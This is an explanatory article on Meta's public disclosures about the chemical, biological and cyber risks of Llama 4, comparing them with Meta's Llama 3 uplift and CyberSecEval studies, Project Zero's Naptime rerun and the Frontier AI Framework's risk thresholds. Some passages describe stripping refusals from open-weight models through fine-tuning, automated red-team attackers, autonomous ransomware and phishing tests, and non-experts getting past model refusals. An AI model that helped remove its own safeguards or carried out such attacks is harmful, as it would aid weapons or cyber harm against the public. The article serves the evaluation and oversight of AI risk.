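# What Meta Disclosed About the Chemical, Biological and Cyber Risks of Llama 4

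## Llama 4, open weights and how developers report dangerous capabilities

Llama 4 is Meta's family of large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text (and, in this case, images) to write replies to prompts. On 5 April 2025, Meta released two of them, Scout and Maverick, and let anyone download their weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. It also published a model card, a document describing the models, with a few sentences on whether they could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Two months earlier, Meta had published its Frontier AI Framework, a policy for deciding which of its most advanced models it may develop and release. Scout and Maverick were the first major Llama models released after that policy.

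Anyone can now download Scout and test it, but testing whether it helps with biological weapons takes specialists, money and questions that their writers mostly keep secret. A company that wants to build on the model, or a government official worried about it, will usually have little information beyond what Meta wrote. How much can an outsider learn about a model's risks from what its developer publishes?

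### Scout, Maverick and Behemoth

Scout has 109 billion parameters, or weights, and Maverick has 400 billion, but each model uses only 17 billion "active" parameters to process a given token (a word or a piece of one). This is because both models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the post that announced the models, Maverick's expert layers send every token to one shared expert and one of 128 others. The amount of computation therefore depends on the number of active parameters, which is about 16 per cent of the total for Scout and 4 per cent for Maverick, while the memory needed depends on the total because all the experts have to be loaded.

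Neither the total nor the active parameter count measures how dangerous a model is, or even how capable. Meta's model card, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct* (2025), gives Maverick 69.8 per cent and Scout 57.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, although the two models have the same number of active parameters. The total parameter count does affect who can run a model, because it determines how much memory the model needs. At two bytes per parameter, Scout takes up about 218 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to four bits reduces that to about 55 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100, a chip that anyone can rent by the hour. Maverick needs a single server of these chips.

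Meta announced a third model, Behemoth, on the same day. It was to have 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total. Meta trained Maverick partly to reproduce Behemoth's outputs, a method called distillation. Meta said it was not yet releasing Behemoth because the model was still training.

Meta never released Behemoth. By May 2025 the expected date had slipped first to June and then to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Nusca (2025), *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a repost from TechCrunch, relays a New York Times report that Meta had finished training the model, held it back over weak internal results and stopped testing it when a new Superintelligence Lab took over. Meta's spokesperson replied that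 the company's position on open models was unchanged and that it had never released everything it developed. In April 2026 The Next Web (2026) still described the release as repeatedly postponed. That same month Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model and its first new one in a year, which *Life After Llama* treats as the end of the Llama strategy. The download page, Meta's *Llama 4*, offered only Scout and Maverick in August 2026. The risk to the public therefore comes from those two models, though Maverick carries some of what Behemoth learned.

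### What open weights change

Most people who use a closed model, such as one of those behind ChatGPT, send prompts to the developer's servers and get answers back. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes releasing a model's weights as "letting anyone download, inspect, and modify it". After that, the developer can't monitor how the copies are used, cut off a user, fix the copies' safeguards or withdraw them.

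Meta learned from its first Llama model that it could not recall model weights once they had spread. In February 2023 it gave the model only to researchers who applied, but within about a week somebody had put the files on BitTorrent, a network in which users pass files directly to one another. Meta got the hosting sites Hugging Face and GitHub to take down particular pages, but copies kept circulating. Meta intended Llama 4 to be copied freely. Its licence bans some uses and, according to the independent survey *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), grants no rights in the models to people or companies based in the European Union. Meta can enforce such terms against a business, but they are unlikely to deter someone planning a poisoning.

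Anyone who has Llama 4's weights can remove or get around its safeguards, some more easily than others. Meta described several in the model card and launch post. Llama Guard is a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs, and a person running the model at home can simply leave it out. Refusals come from fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of how to respond. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model again on examples in which it complies, and the refusals weaken or disappear. This takes very little computation compared with the original training, which for Scout took 5 million hours on H100 GPUs. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data should hold up better, because the model never learned what the filter removed. But a user who has the missing documents can train the model on them or paste them into the prompt, which Meta says can hold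 ten million tokens in Scout.

All this makes the tests before release very important, because they are the developer's last chance to act on bad results. The tests have to cover more than the model as it ships. They need to assess what it could do after someone has removed its refusals and connected it to other software, perhaps a year or two later with better methods than existed at release.

On the other hand, open weights let outsiders study the model itself instead of taking the developer's word for its behaviour, and Meta holds that openness "drives innovation and is good for developers". An irrevocable release also does no harm if the model adds nothing to what a criminal can already get from a library and a search engine. Whether it adds anything has to be measured, and outsiders can make their own measurements only after the release. Meta's leadership has wavered on openness. In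 July 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had written that the company must be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta later released Muse Spark as a closed model. It then returned to open releases, with the small Muse Glimmer models in August 2026 and, in October, the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, twice Maverick's total (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

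### The vocabulary of testing

Developers publish what they know about a model in two main kinds of document. A *model card* accompanies the model and describes its training, intended use, test results and safety measures. The Llama 4 card covers details ranging from the supported languages to the 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide that Meta attributes to the training. A *technical report*, such as Meta's July 2024 paper on Llama 3, is longer and explains methods and experiments in enough detail for other researchers to criticise them.

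*Red teaming* means attacking a model to find out how it fails. Meta's launch post mentions an automated version, Generative Offensive Agent Testing, in which software simulates an attacker of medium skill and tries to get the model to misbehave over several turns of conversation. Red teaming of this kind mostly measures whether a model will give a harmful answer. A *dangerous capability evaluation* measures whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. Testers might, for instance, switch off the refusals and ask the questions a virologist would ask about why a culture keeps dying. Both measurements matter for a closed model, but a good record of refusing is worth much less for an open one, because anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away.

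Testers usually measure a model's cybersecurity skills with *capture-the-flag challenges*, or CTFs, hacking exercises that end when the player finds a hidden string. A tester might set up a web server with a known flaw, hide the string in its database and see whether the model can break in and return it. Scoring is automatic and leaves little room for dispute. CTFs are simpler than real attacks, however, because the player knows that a way in exists and usually nobody is defending the server.

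Unlike either kind of test, an *uplift study* directly measures whether people do better with the model than without it. Researchers might give two groups of volunteers a search engine, give one group the model as well, ask both to plan the same laboratory task, and have experts mark the plans. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Such studies are slow, and small ones give imprecise results. If 12 of 40 people succeed without the model and 14 of 40 succeed with it, the measured uplift is 5 percentage points. But the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or a gain of 25 points. A developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift" from that study, even though it would have ruled out very little.

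*Elicitation* is the work of bringing out a model's full ability in a test, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or retraining. A simple example is allowing ten tries at a hacking challenge instead of one. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The same model can therefore look weak or capable depending on how many tries the tester allows. Meta discloses that its ordinary benchmarks used no worked examples in the prompt, no voting among several answers and no extra computation for parallel attempts. These conditions are sensible for comparing products, but an attacker does not have to follow them.

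### Test, result and reasoning

To judge a safety claim, outsiders need to know the test, the result, and the reasoning that connects the result to the conclusion. In a hypothetical example, a developer retrains its model not to refuse, gives it web search and several attempts at each question, and tests it on 200 questions about troubleshooting virus cultures. The model gets 30 per cent right, while professional virologists, also with web search, get 50 per cent. The developer reasons that the model knows less than the experts whose help a would-be attacker lacks, and concludes that the model does not meaningfully help anyone to make a biological weapon.

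A reader can object that experts are the wrong comparison. If untrained people with a search engine score 10 per cent, the model scores three times as high as the people one should worry about, and the same 30 per cent supports the opposite conclusion. The developer might answer that written questions don't test the manual skills that amateurs lack. Readers can follow and assess this argument only if they have both the scores and the reasoning. If the developer published only the scores, they would have no indication of whether 30 per cent is a lot. With only the reasoning, they would have to trust the developer's assurance that the scores were low enough.

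Leaving out details of the test is harmful in a less obvious way, because a score means little unless readers know which model was tested and under what conditions. Llama 4's launch provided an example unrelated to weapons. Meta's launch post advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and attributed it to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the version it released. LMArena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. A safety test could mislead in the opposite direction, because testing a model with its refusals intact, or without tools, will tend to understate what the released weights can do.

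A developer's account of its testing matters most when the tests find no dangerous ability. A model that breaks into a server has shown that it can break into that server, even if the test method was flawed. But a failure may reflect either the model's limits or a tester who stopped too soon. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is therefore only as strong as the effort made to find it, and readers can assess that effort only if the developer describes it.

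Developers can publish the number of questions, the scores and the comparison groups without revealing dangerous instructions, such as how to grow a virus. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which accompanied its closed 2026 model, covers the company's risk thresholds, evaluation methods, findings on chemical, biological and cyber risk, and how it decided to launch the model. In the Llama 4 card, Meta described its tests for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks in general terms and gave no scores.

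## What Meta reported for Llama 3 in July 2024

Meta had published far more about the previous generation of Llama. On 23 July 2024 it released the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, together with two papers. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the whole project and includes a short account of tests for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's cyber tests at length. Both papers call the models Llama 3. They show what Meta was willing to publish less than nine months before Llama 4, but their results don't indicate what AI can do now, because other models have long since surpassed Llama 3.

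### The chemical and biological study

Meta ran an uplift study to test whether Llama 3 would help people plan a chemical or biological attack. It recruited participants according to their scientific or operational background and put them in teams of two. Low-skill teams had no formal training, while moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience. Each team had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering how to acquire, produce, weaponize and deliver the agent. The scenarios pushed them to deal with restricted materials, real laboratory protocols and the risk of getting caught.

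The control teams had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3, which Meta had equipped with web search, a Python interpreter, the calculation engine Wolfram Alpha and a searchable store of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then marked the plans at each of the four stages for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. To even out differences between markers, Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts judge separately, see a summary of the group's judgements and then revise their own. Meta combined the marks into one overall score.

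Meta reported "no significant uplift" for all the teams together, for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models separately, and for chemical and biological scenarios separately. After reviewing the results with weapons experts, Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely or more dangerous.

The design is quite good, and the tools made it a fairer test of the model than a bare chat window would have been. But Meta published almost nothing about the results. It left out the number of teams, each group's average score, the difference between the averages and the margin of error. Meta did say that a "robust power analysis" showed the sample was large enough. A power analysis calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, so this assurance means little unless readers know that size.

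As a rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/*d*² teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between the groups' averages, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Meta would have needed 25 teams per group to detect a difference of 0.8, which statisticians conventionally call large, and 64 teams per group, or 256 people in all, to detect a medium difference of 0.5. Its description of the study fits either size. The separate results for each model and weapon type are even weaker evidence, because each comes from only some of the teams.

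Meta's post for a general audience, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), went a little further than the paper. According to the post, Meta had "not detected a meaningful uplift", which is a stronger claim than "no significant uplift". A study can report the latter simply because it was small. The post also describes the study as testing whether the model helped people "plan or carry out" attacks, although the participants only wrote plans.

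Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) that Meta had apparently tested only the version trained to avoid dangerous behaviour. It noted that researchers had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for $200. Meta's account of the chemical and biological study doesn't mention removing refusals, so the study may have understated the help a determined attacker could get. The objection applies less to the cyber tests, because Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" models, without the safety training, for their phishing test and an "unmoderated" model for their other two main experiments.

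Other evaluators at the time also left out details, as Meta did. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, lists a study in which Mouton and colleagues gave their sample size, 45, but not the models they tested. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without fully describing its methods or the statistical significance. No study in the review that compared a language model with the internet alone found a significant increase in risk, so Meta's result agreed with the others.

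That agreement ended as models improved. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested newer models on biology tasks that people can do at a computer. According to Scale Labs, which ran the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, non-experts using AI consistently outperformed a group limited to internet search. On several benchmarks they also outperformed trained experts, and the models' refusals did little to stop the non-experts from getting the information.

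### Sixty-two volunteers and two practice machines

The report on the hacking study is much easier to check. Wan and colleagues advertised for volunteers inside Meta. Of the 141 who came forward, 97 were eligible and 62 finished. Half were experts, with experience such as professional penetration testing, and half were "novices", who had technical backgrounds but did not specialise in security.

Each participant spent an hour attacking one practice machine using a search engine, then an hour attacking another using a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The machines came from Hack The Box, a hacking-training service, and the researchers randomised which machine each person faced first. They measured progress in four phases: scanning the network, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, but the study's lead checked their command histories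 against written criteria and corrected the times.

The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22 per cent. That is a rise from 26 to 31 per cent of the 124 phases that 31 people could have completed. On phases they reached in both hours, they were about nine minutes faster with the model. The p-value was 0.34, so if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with the model (p = 0.75). No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour.

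Wan and colleagues listed many weaknesses in their study. Everyone used the model second, so the novices may have improved through practice. On the other hand, some participants may have been rushing to a meeting by then, and one waited for the model to finish its long answers because the observers might want them. The machines were among the easiest available. The sample was smaller than the researchers wanted, and they acknowledged that it could reveal only large effects.

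They conclude in the main text that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". In the appendix they are more cautious, writing that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the model, chance or some bias caused the improvement. The appendix is right, because a 22 per cent gain with this much uncertainty shows neither that the model helped nor that the benefit was marginal. Readers can make this criticism because Meta published the counts, the p-values and the order of the two stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the same study in one paragraph, which gives the number of volunteers and calls the uplift "insignificant" but includes no completion figures.

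### Autonomous attacks and phishing

Wan and colleagues also tested whether models could carry out a ransomware attack without human help. A program ran each of the model's commands on an attacking computer and returned the output as the next prompt, for 100 rounds. The target was a Windows server the researchers had set up to be vulnerable. They gave the model a list of five leaked usernames and passwords, one of which worked.

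Wan and colleagues completed 85 runs: 23 with Llama 3 405B, 20 with Llama 3 70B, 22 with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 20 with Alibaba's Qwen2 72B. The Llama models were good at finding open ports and network services, but every attempt to exploit a weakness or keep access to the machine failed. The researchers judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks to be low.

The researchers reported 23 failures in 23 runs. If the runs were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A rate that high would matter to an attacker who can leave the program running overnight. The researchers also warned that they had not tried advanced prompting, such as asking the model to reason step by step, and that skilled users might get better results with it or with fine-tuning. They published the test code, including the code for building the target,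 so sceptics could try these improvements themselves.

The third main experiment tested spear phishing, which means deceiving a particular person with messages tailored to them. One language model played an attacker trying to persuade a victim to do something like install malware. Another played the victim, with an invented job, interests and background. A judge model scored 250 of these conversations for each attacker, and four people rated a sample of ten cases without knowing which model had written what. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), they gave average scores of 2.62 to Llama 3 405B, 2.90 to GPT-4 Turbo and 1.53 to Mixtral 8x22B, a French open-weight model.

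*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* adds success rates of 14 per cent for the 405B model and 24 per cent for the smaller 70B. It also discloses that Llama 3 70B served as both the victim and the judge, so the 70B model's attempts were made on one copy of itself and scored by another. Its 24 per cent figure still has some value, but the ranking of the two models deserves little weight. Real people might also be easier or harder to fool than either model.

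Wan and colleagues argued that Llama 3 was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models that were already available, not that it was bad at phishing. This kind of argument can be sound even if the model is quite capable, because it depends on what else is available.

Because Meta published two papers, readers could also see a discrepancy between them. One paper reported that Llama 3 405B agreed to run malicious code in an attached interpreter 10.4 per cent of the time when tested, while the other reported 1 per cent.

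### From 5 to 100 per cent

An episode from earlier in 2024 shows what outsiders can do with a published method. In April, *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024), the previous version of Meta's cyber tests, measured whether language models could exploit flaws in small programs. One set of challenges involved buffer overflows. A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory, and if a program doesn't check the length of its input, a long enough input spills into adjacent memory. The model had to write an input that overflowed the buffer and changed a value stored next to it. It scored 0.5 for changing the value at all and 1.0 for changing it to a number in the required range.

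Most models scored zero on the buffer overflows, and none did well on the exploitation tests overall. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

In June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, reran the tests. They noticed that Meta's prompt gave the model a whole source file and demanded a single answer with no reasoning. Human security researchers instead form a hypothesis, test it, see what the program does and try again. Glazunov and Brand built a system called Naptime to let models work the same way. It let them reason and gave them a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter and a debugger (a program that shows what is happening in memory as the code runs). A model could take up to 16 steps per attempt, and the system automatically checked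 whether the attempt had worked.

GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflows rose from the 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt several times and kept the best result, which makes it possible to see where the improvement came from:

| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow tests | Best of 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
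| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reasoning and tools closed most of the gap, and repeated attempts closed the rest. With Meta's prompt, repeated attempts produced only half-solutions, so the score would probably have stalled at around 0.50 even with many more attempts. Bhatt and colleagues had also queried each model several times, but they averaged the scores, whereas an attacker who can tell when an exploit has worked cares about the best attempt.

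Elicitation did not help every model equally. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, reached only 0.21 with Naptime after 20 attempts. On a second set of tests, with more varied memory flaws, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.16 to 0.76. But Glazunov and Brand found that some programs had an unintended, easy way to crash them. After they removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

Naptime's results came from OpenAI's and Google's models, so they did not show that Llama 3 was dangerous. They did not show that GPT-4 Turbo was a serious hacker either. Glazunov and Brand stressed that the challenges were short programs that always contained a bug, and that models needed substantial progress before they could have much effect on professionals' daily work. Meta's conclusion may well have been true in April 2024, but the low scores did not support it, because a model that could solve every buffer overflow challenge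 would also have scored about 5 per cent under Meta's conditions.

GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5 per cent mostly reflected the prompt, but a reader given only the score would naturally have taken it as a measure of the model's ability. Glazunov and Brand could find the problem because Meta had published its tests and code.

In July, Wan and colleagues at Meta cited Naptime's twentyfold improvement and named better elicitation as a direction for future work, but they ran the exploitation tests on Llama 3 without tools or worked examples. They reported that the 405B model beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than 20 per cent, and that this was not a breakthrough. The comparison shows which model did better under those conditions, but not how well either would have done with a debugger.

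## The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 and its risk thresholds

On 21 May 2024, two months before Meta released Llama 3.1, it and 15 other organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to set public thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the signatory would not develop or deploy the model.

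The signatories also promised "public transparency" about how they carried this out. They could withhold details that would increase the risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, but they would share these with trusted parties such as their home governments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments added that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not specify who should be able to do so.

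The commitments were voluntary, and companies had until the next AI summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a framework. Of the 20 companies that had signed by December 2025, 12 had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy (Meta, 2025) with this date and the label "Version 1.1", although Meta calls the text its "first iteration". A revised document can keep its original date, so it is unclear whether version 1.0 or 1.1 was in force when Llama 4 came out on 5 April. The thresholds are probably the same in both versions. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) quoted the central test for critical risk on 6 February, METR quoted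 it again in December, and both quotations match version 1.1.

### From outcomes to tests

Under the framework, Meta starts with the harms it wants to prevent and works backwards to the tests. A catastrophic outcome is a large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm that could plausibly result directly from access to a frontier model. Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria:

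- *Plausible*: Meta can identify a path to the outcome and simulate at least part of it.
- *Catastrophic*: the harm would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- *Net new*: existing tools and resources do not already allow the outcome at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the effects immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent them once the outcome had occurred.

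Meta included six outcomes:

| Outcome | In plain words | Example of an enabling capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | A model breaks into a well-defended company network and completes the whole attack automatically | Solving complex CTFs as reliably as a professional |
| Cyber 2 | A model finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | Finding and exploiting flaws in large, real programs |
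| Cyber 3 | Automated scams, run from the first message to the movement of the money, cause widespread economic damage | Planning and carrying out long tasks with web tools |
| CB 1 | People with low or moderate skills obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact | PhD-level knowledge of the relevant speciality, explained so that a non-expert can follow |
| CB 2 | Highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known agents | PhD-level knowledge and the use of biological design software |
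| CB 3 | Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | The same as for CB 2 |

Meta describes eight threat scenarios, each covering an essential part of the path to one of these outcomes. The Cyber 2 scenario concerns flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find on average. In one of the two CB 1 scenarios, small groups with low or moderate skills reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures. Its enabling capabilities include setting out complete procedures and interpreting scientific data, such as images. Meta published only examples of enabling capabilities and withheld the detailed steps of each scenario, saying it was still working out how to balance transparency and security.

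Meta first chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', to predict what the new model will be able to do. It then tests an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, for the enabling capabilities. Meta calls this an "absence validation test" because it is meant to confirm that the model lacks the skills a scenario requires. If the model performs too poorly to enable any scenario, Meta continues training and monitoring it.

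If the model performs well enough, Meta runs further tests, which may include uplift studies, to see whether the model could enable the scenario itself. The testers try to equip the model with the tools and software that an attacker might add, and they may consider whether the attacker could get the necessary money, computing power, materials and laboratory space. They typically repeat the tests as training ends. Reviewers then assess the residual risk after mitigations, and a leadership team either approves the release or asks for more testing or mitigations.

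The framework has no fixed list of tests. Meta chooses them based on the model's abilities and the latest research, and gives its own CyberSecEval as an example for cyber risk. A test meant to show that a model lacks an ability, if run like CyberSecEval's 2024 buffer overflow tests, would have missed an ability that GPT-4 Turbo had.

The method also depends on each scenario being essential to the outcome. If a group cannot make a weapon without laboratory work, and the model does not enable the group to complete that work, the model cannot bring about the outcome. This inference fails if the group can avoid the laboratory work, for instance by recruiting a trained scientist.

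### Moderate, high and critical

Meta assigns each model to one of three levels:

| Level | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts |
| High | The model "provides significant uplift towards execution of a threat scenario" but does not enable the execution of any | Do not release, restrict access to a core research team, and try to reduce the risk to moderate |
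| Moderate | The model "would not provide significant uplift towards execution of a threat scenario" | Release, with security and mitigations that depend on the test results and the kind of release |

A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta measures uplift against a control group that has existing resources, including textbooks, the internet and AI models.

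As an example limited to Cyber 1, suppose Meta trains a model that it hopes to release with open weights. An early checkpoint solves few difficult capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges, so training continues. The nearly finished model solves most of them. Meta therefore builds a copy of a fully patched company network and recruits 40 teams of moderately skilled hackers to steal a file from it. Twenty teams use existing tools, and four of those teams succeed. The other 20 teams use the same tools and the new model.

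If five of those 20 succeed, Meta could reasonably decide that the model gives no significant uplift. The model would then be moderate-risk, and Meta could release it. If 12 succeed, but only because people guide the model through each stage, the uplift looks significant even though the model has not automated the attack. The model is then high-risk, and Meta must not release the weights. Meta might still offer the model through its own servers if filters and monitoring reduced the risk to moderate, because the assessment takes the planned form of release into account.

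If the model could instead complete the theft alone for $200, when criminals charge $20,000 for the same service and no existing tool can automate it, the model would uniquely enable the scenario, so Meta would pause development. Meta would then try to mitigate the risk and look for other barriers to the catastrophic outcome. If there were none, development would stay paused until Meta found adequate mitigations.

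If Meta finds another barrier, it adds a scenario for that barrier to the framework, and the model's risk rating can drop to high. This makes more sense for biological weapons than for Cyber 1, where the scenario is nearly the same as the outcome. With biological weapons, a model might get amateurs through the laboratory work while they still had no way to obtain restricted materials.

A model's risk level also depends on what other companies have released. Suppose a rival has already released a model that can carry out the same theft for $200. The control teams can use that model, so Meta's gives them little or no uplift and no longer uniquely enables the theft. Meta's model is now moderate risk instead of critical, although its capabilities haven't changed.

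### Thresholds without numbers

The example had to use invented results because the framework contains no numerical thresholds. Meta writes in one footnote that the science of evaluation is not robust enough to provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift", and in another that current evaluations do not allow a fixed set of metrics for "sufficient performance" on the enabling capabilities. Experts therefore judge both by weighing the evidence, involving outsiders "where appropriate", and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment of uplift.

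The framework does not specify how large an uplift must be to count as significant, or whether uncertainty in the result is a reason to release the model or to hold it back. If seven of the 20 teams with the model had succeeded, against four of the 20 without it, the measured uplift would have been 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 points either way. Meta would have had to decide both questions. The people making those decisions work for a company that wants to release the model, and they can make them after seeing the results.

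Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of 12 companies' policies, that Meta should publish the tests and cut-offs it currently uses, even though a fixed set of metrics may be impossible. These could be conservative until better ones exist. Other companies had set some numerical thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example, was a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

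When a company publishes numerical thresholds, outsiders can also see if it abandons them. xAI, the developer of Grok, put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with cyber results that exceeded those thresholds, then published a final version of the framework without them in August. Meta has published no numerical thresholds, so outsiders couldn't tell if it did the same.

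### What Meta promised to publish

In section 2.2 of the framework, on transparency, Meta says it intends to keep releasing models openly. It also plans to keep publishing "relevant information" about how it develops and tests them, for example in model cards and research papers, and to give guidance to people who deploy the models. It argues that open weights are a form of transparency because outsiders can test the model.

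This promise is weak because Meta does not commit to publishing test results, the level it assigns to a model or the reasons for its decision, and it can decide which information is "relevant". A short model card could satisfy section 2.2. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft made more specific commitments. OpenAI committed to publishing the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations and its reasoning for major deployments, and Microsoft committed to publishing each model's risk classification.

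The Seoul commitments arguably required more of Meta than its own framework did. They call for public transparency about whether a company assesses its models against its thresholds, which is hard to provide without disclosing the outcome. The exception for dangerous or commercially sensitive information would cover the details of a pathogen test, but it is difficult to see how it could cover a risk rating such as "moderate".

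### Why Meta chose outcomes

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists other ways a company can define a threshold: by a particular capability, by a numerical likelihood or severity of harm, or by the amount of computing power used in training.

Meta's main argument against capability thresholds is that the same skill can do good or harm. A model that finds software flaws is equally useful to people who repair software and people who attack it. A threshold based on that skill alone could block a helpful model, so Meta instead considers whether someone could actually use the model to cause a catastrophe. Meta also argues that outcomes are a more lasting basis for policy than capabilities, because technology changes faster than the disasters people want to prevent. Starting from outcomes, it adds, lets it concentrate on the most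 urgent dangers instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks".

The choice also suited Meta's release strategy. The announcement, Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), described open-source AI as "not optional" and essential to American leadership in technology. Meta will consider benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release any model below the critical level. It also states that it will not release a high-risk model externally, so the benefits presumably cannot override that rule.

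In practice, Meta's approach differs less from other companies' than this argument suggests. Meta still tests for capabilities first, and other companies also describe their thresholds in terms of harm. OpenAI's high threshold for biological and chemical risk, which METR reproduces, covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. This is close to Meta's CB 1. The advantage of Meta's approach is that the company must explain how a capability would lead to a disaster, so experts can criticise the path it describes.

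### Objections to the thresholds

Meta set a very high bar for its cyber outcomes. Cyber 1 concerns an automated attack on a network with up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Many hospitals and local councils are easier targets, and a model that cheaply automated attacks on them could do great damage while falling well short of Cyber 1. The Emirati company G42, by contrast, wrote its cyber threshold to cover "unsecured or secured targets".

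Criminals already break into badly defended networks, so Meta could answer that this outcome is not net new. It could also answer that it assesses less extreme risks outside the framework. But an outcome can be net new because of its scale. Attacking thousands of hospitals at once would surely qualify, and none of the three cyber outcomes clearly covers it.

The Center for AI Policy also criticized the word "uniquely", objecting that a reader cannot tell whether a model uniquely enables a scenario if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. The framework's appendix mostly resolves this. If the same people could carry out the scenario with another available model, it could occur without Meta's model, so Meta's model is not critical. The existence of human experts matters less because each scenario specifies who is acting, and a professional's ability to do the laboratory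 work does not help a group of amateurs unless the professional joins them.

This rule is defensible because releasing a model adds little harm when equally dangerous tools are already available, but the baseline rises with every release. If 10 per cent of attackers succeed with existing tools and each new generation of models adds five percentage points, the success rate reaches 40 per cent after six generations. Meta would still rate every one of those models as moderate risk if it never considered a five-point increase significant.

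A fixed baseline avoids this. According to the policies METR quotes, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. But Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum's argument that static thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if their competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

The "high" and "critical" thresholds also may not always differ. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 today and a new model reduces the cost to $80,000. A gang with $90,000 could then carry out an attack that would not occur without the model. On this reading, almost any useful saving makes a model critical rather than merely high-risk.

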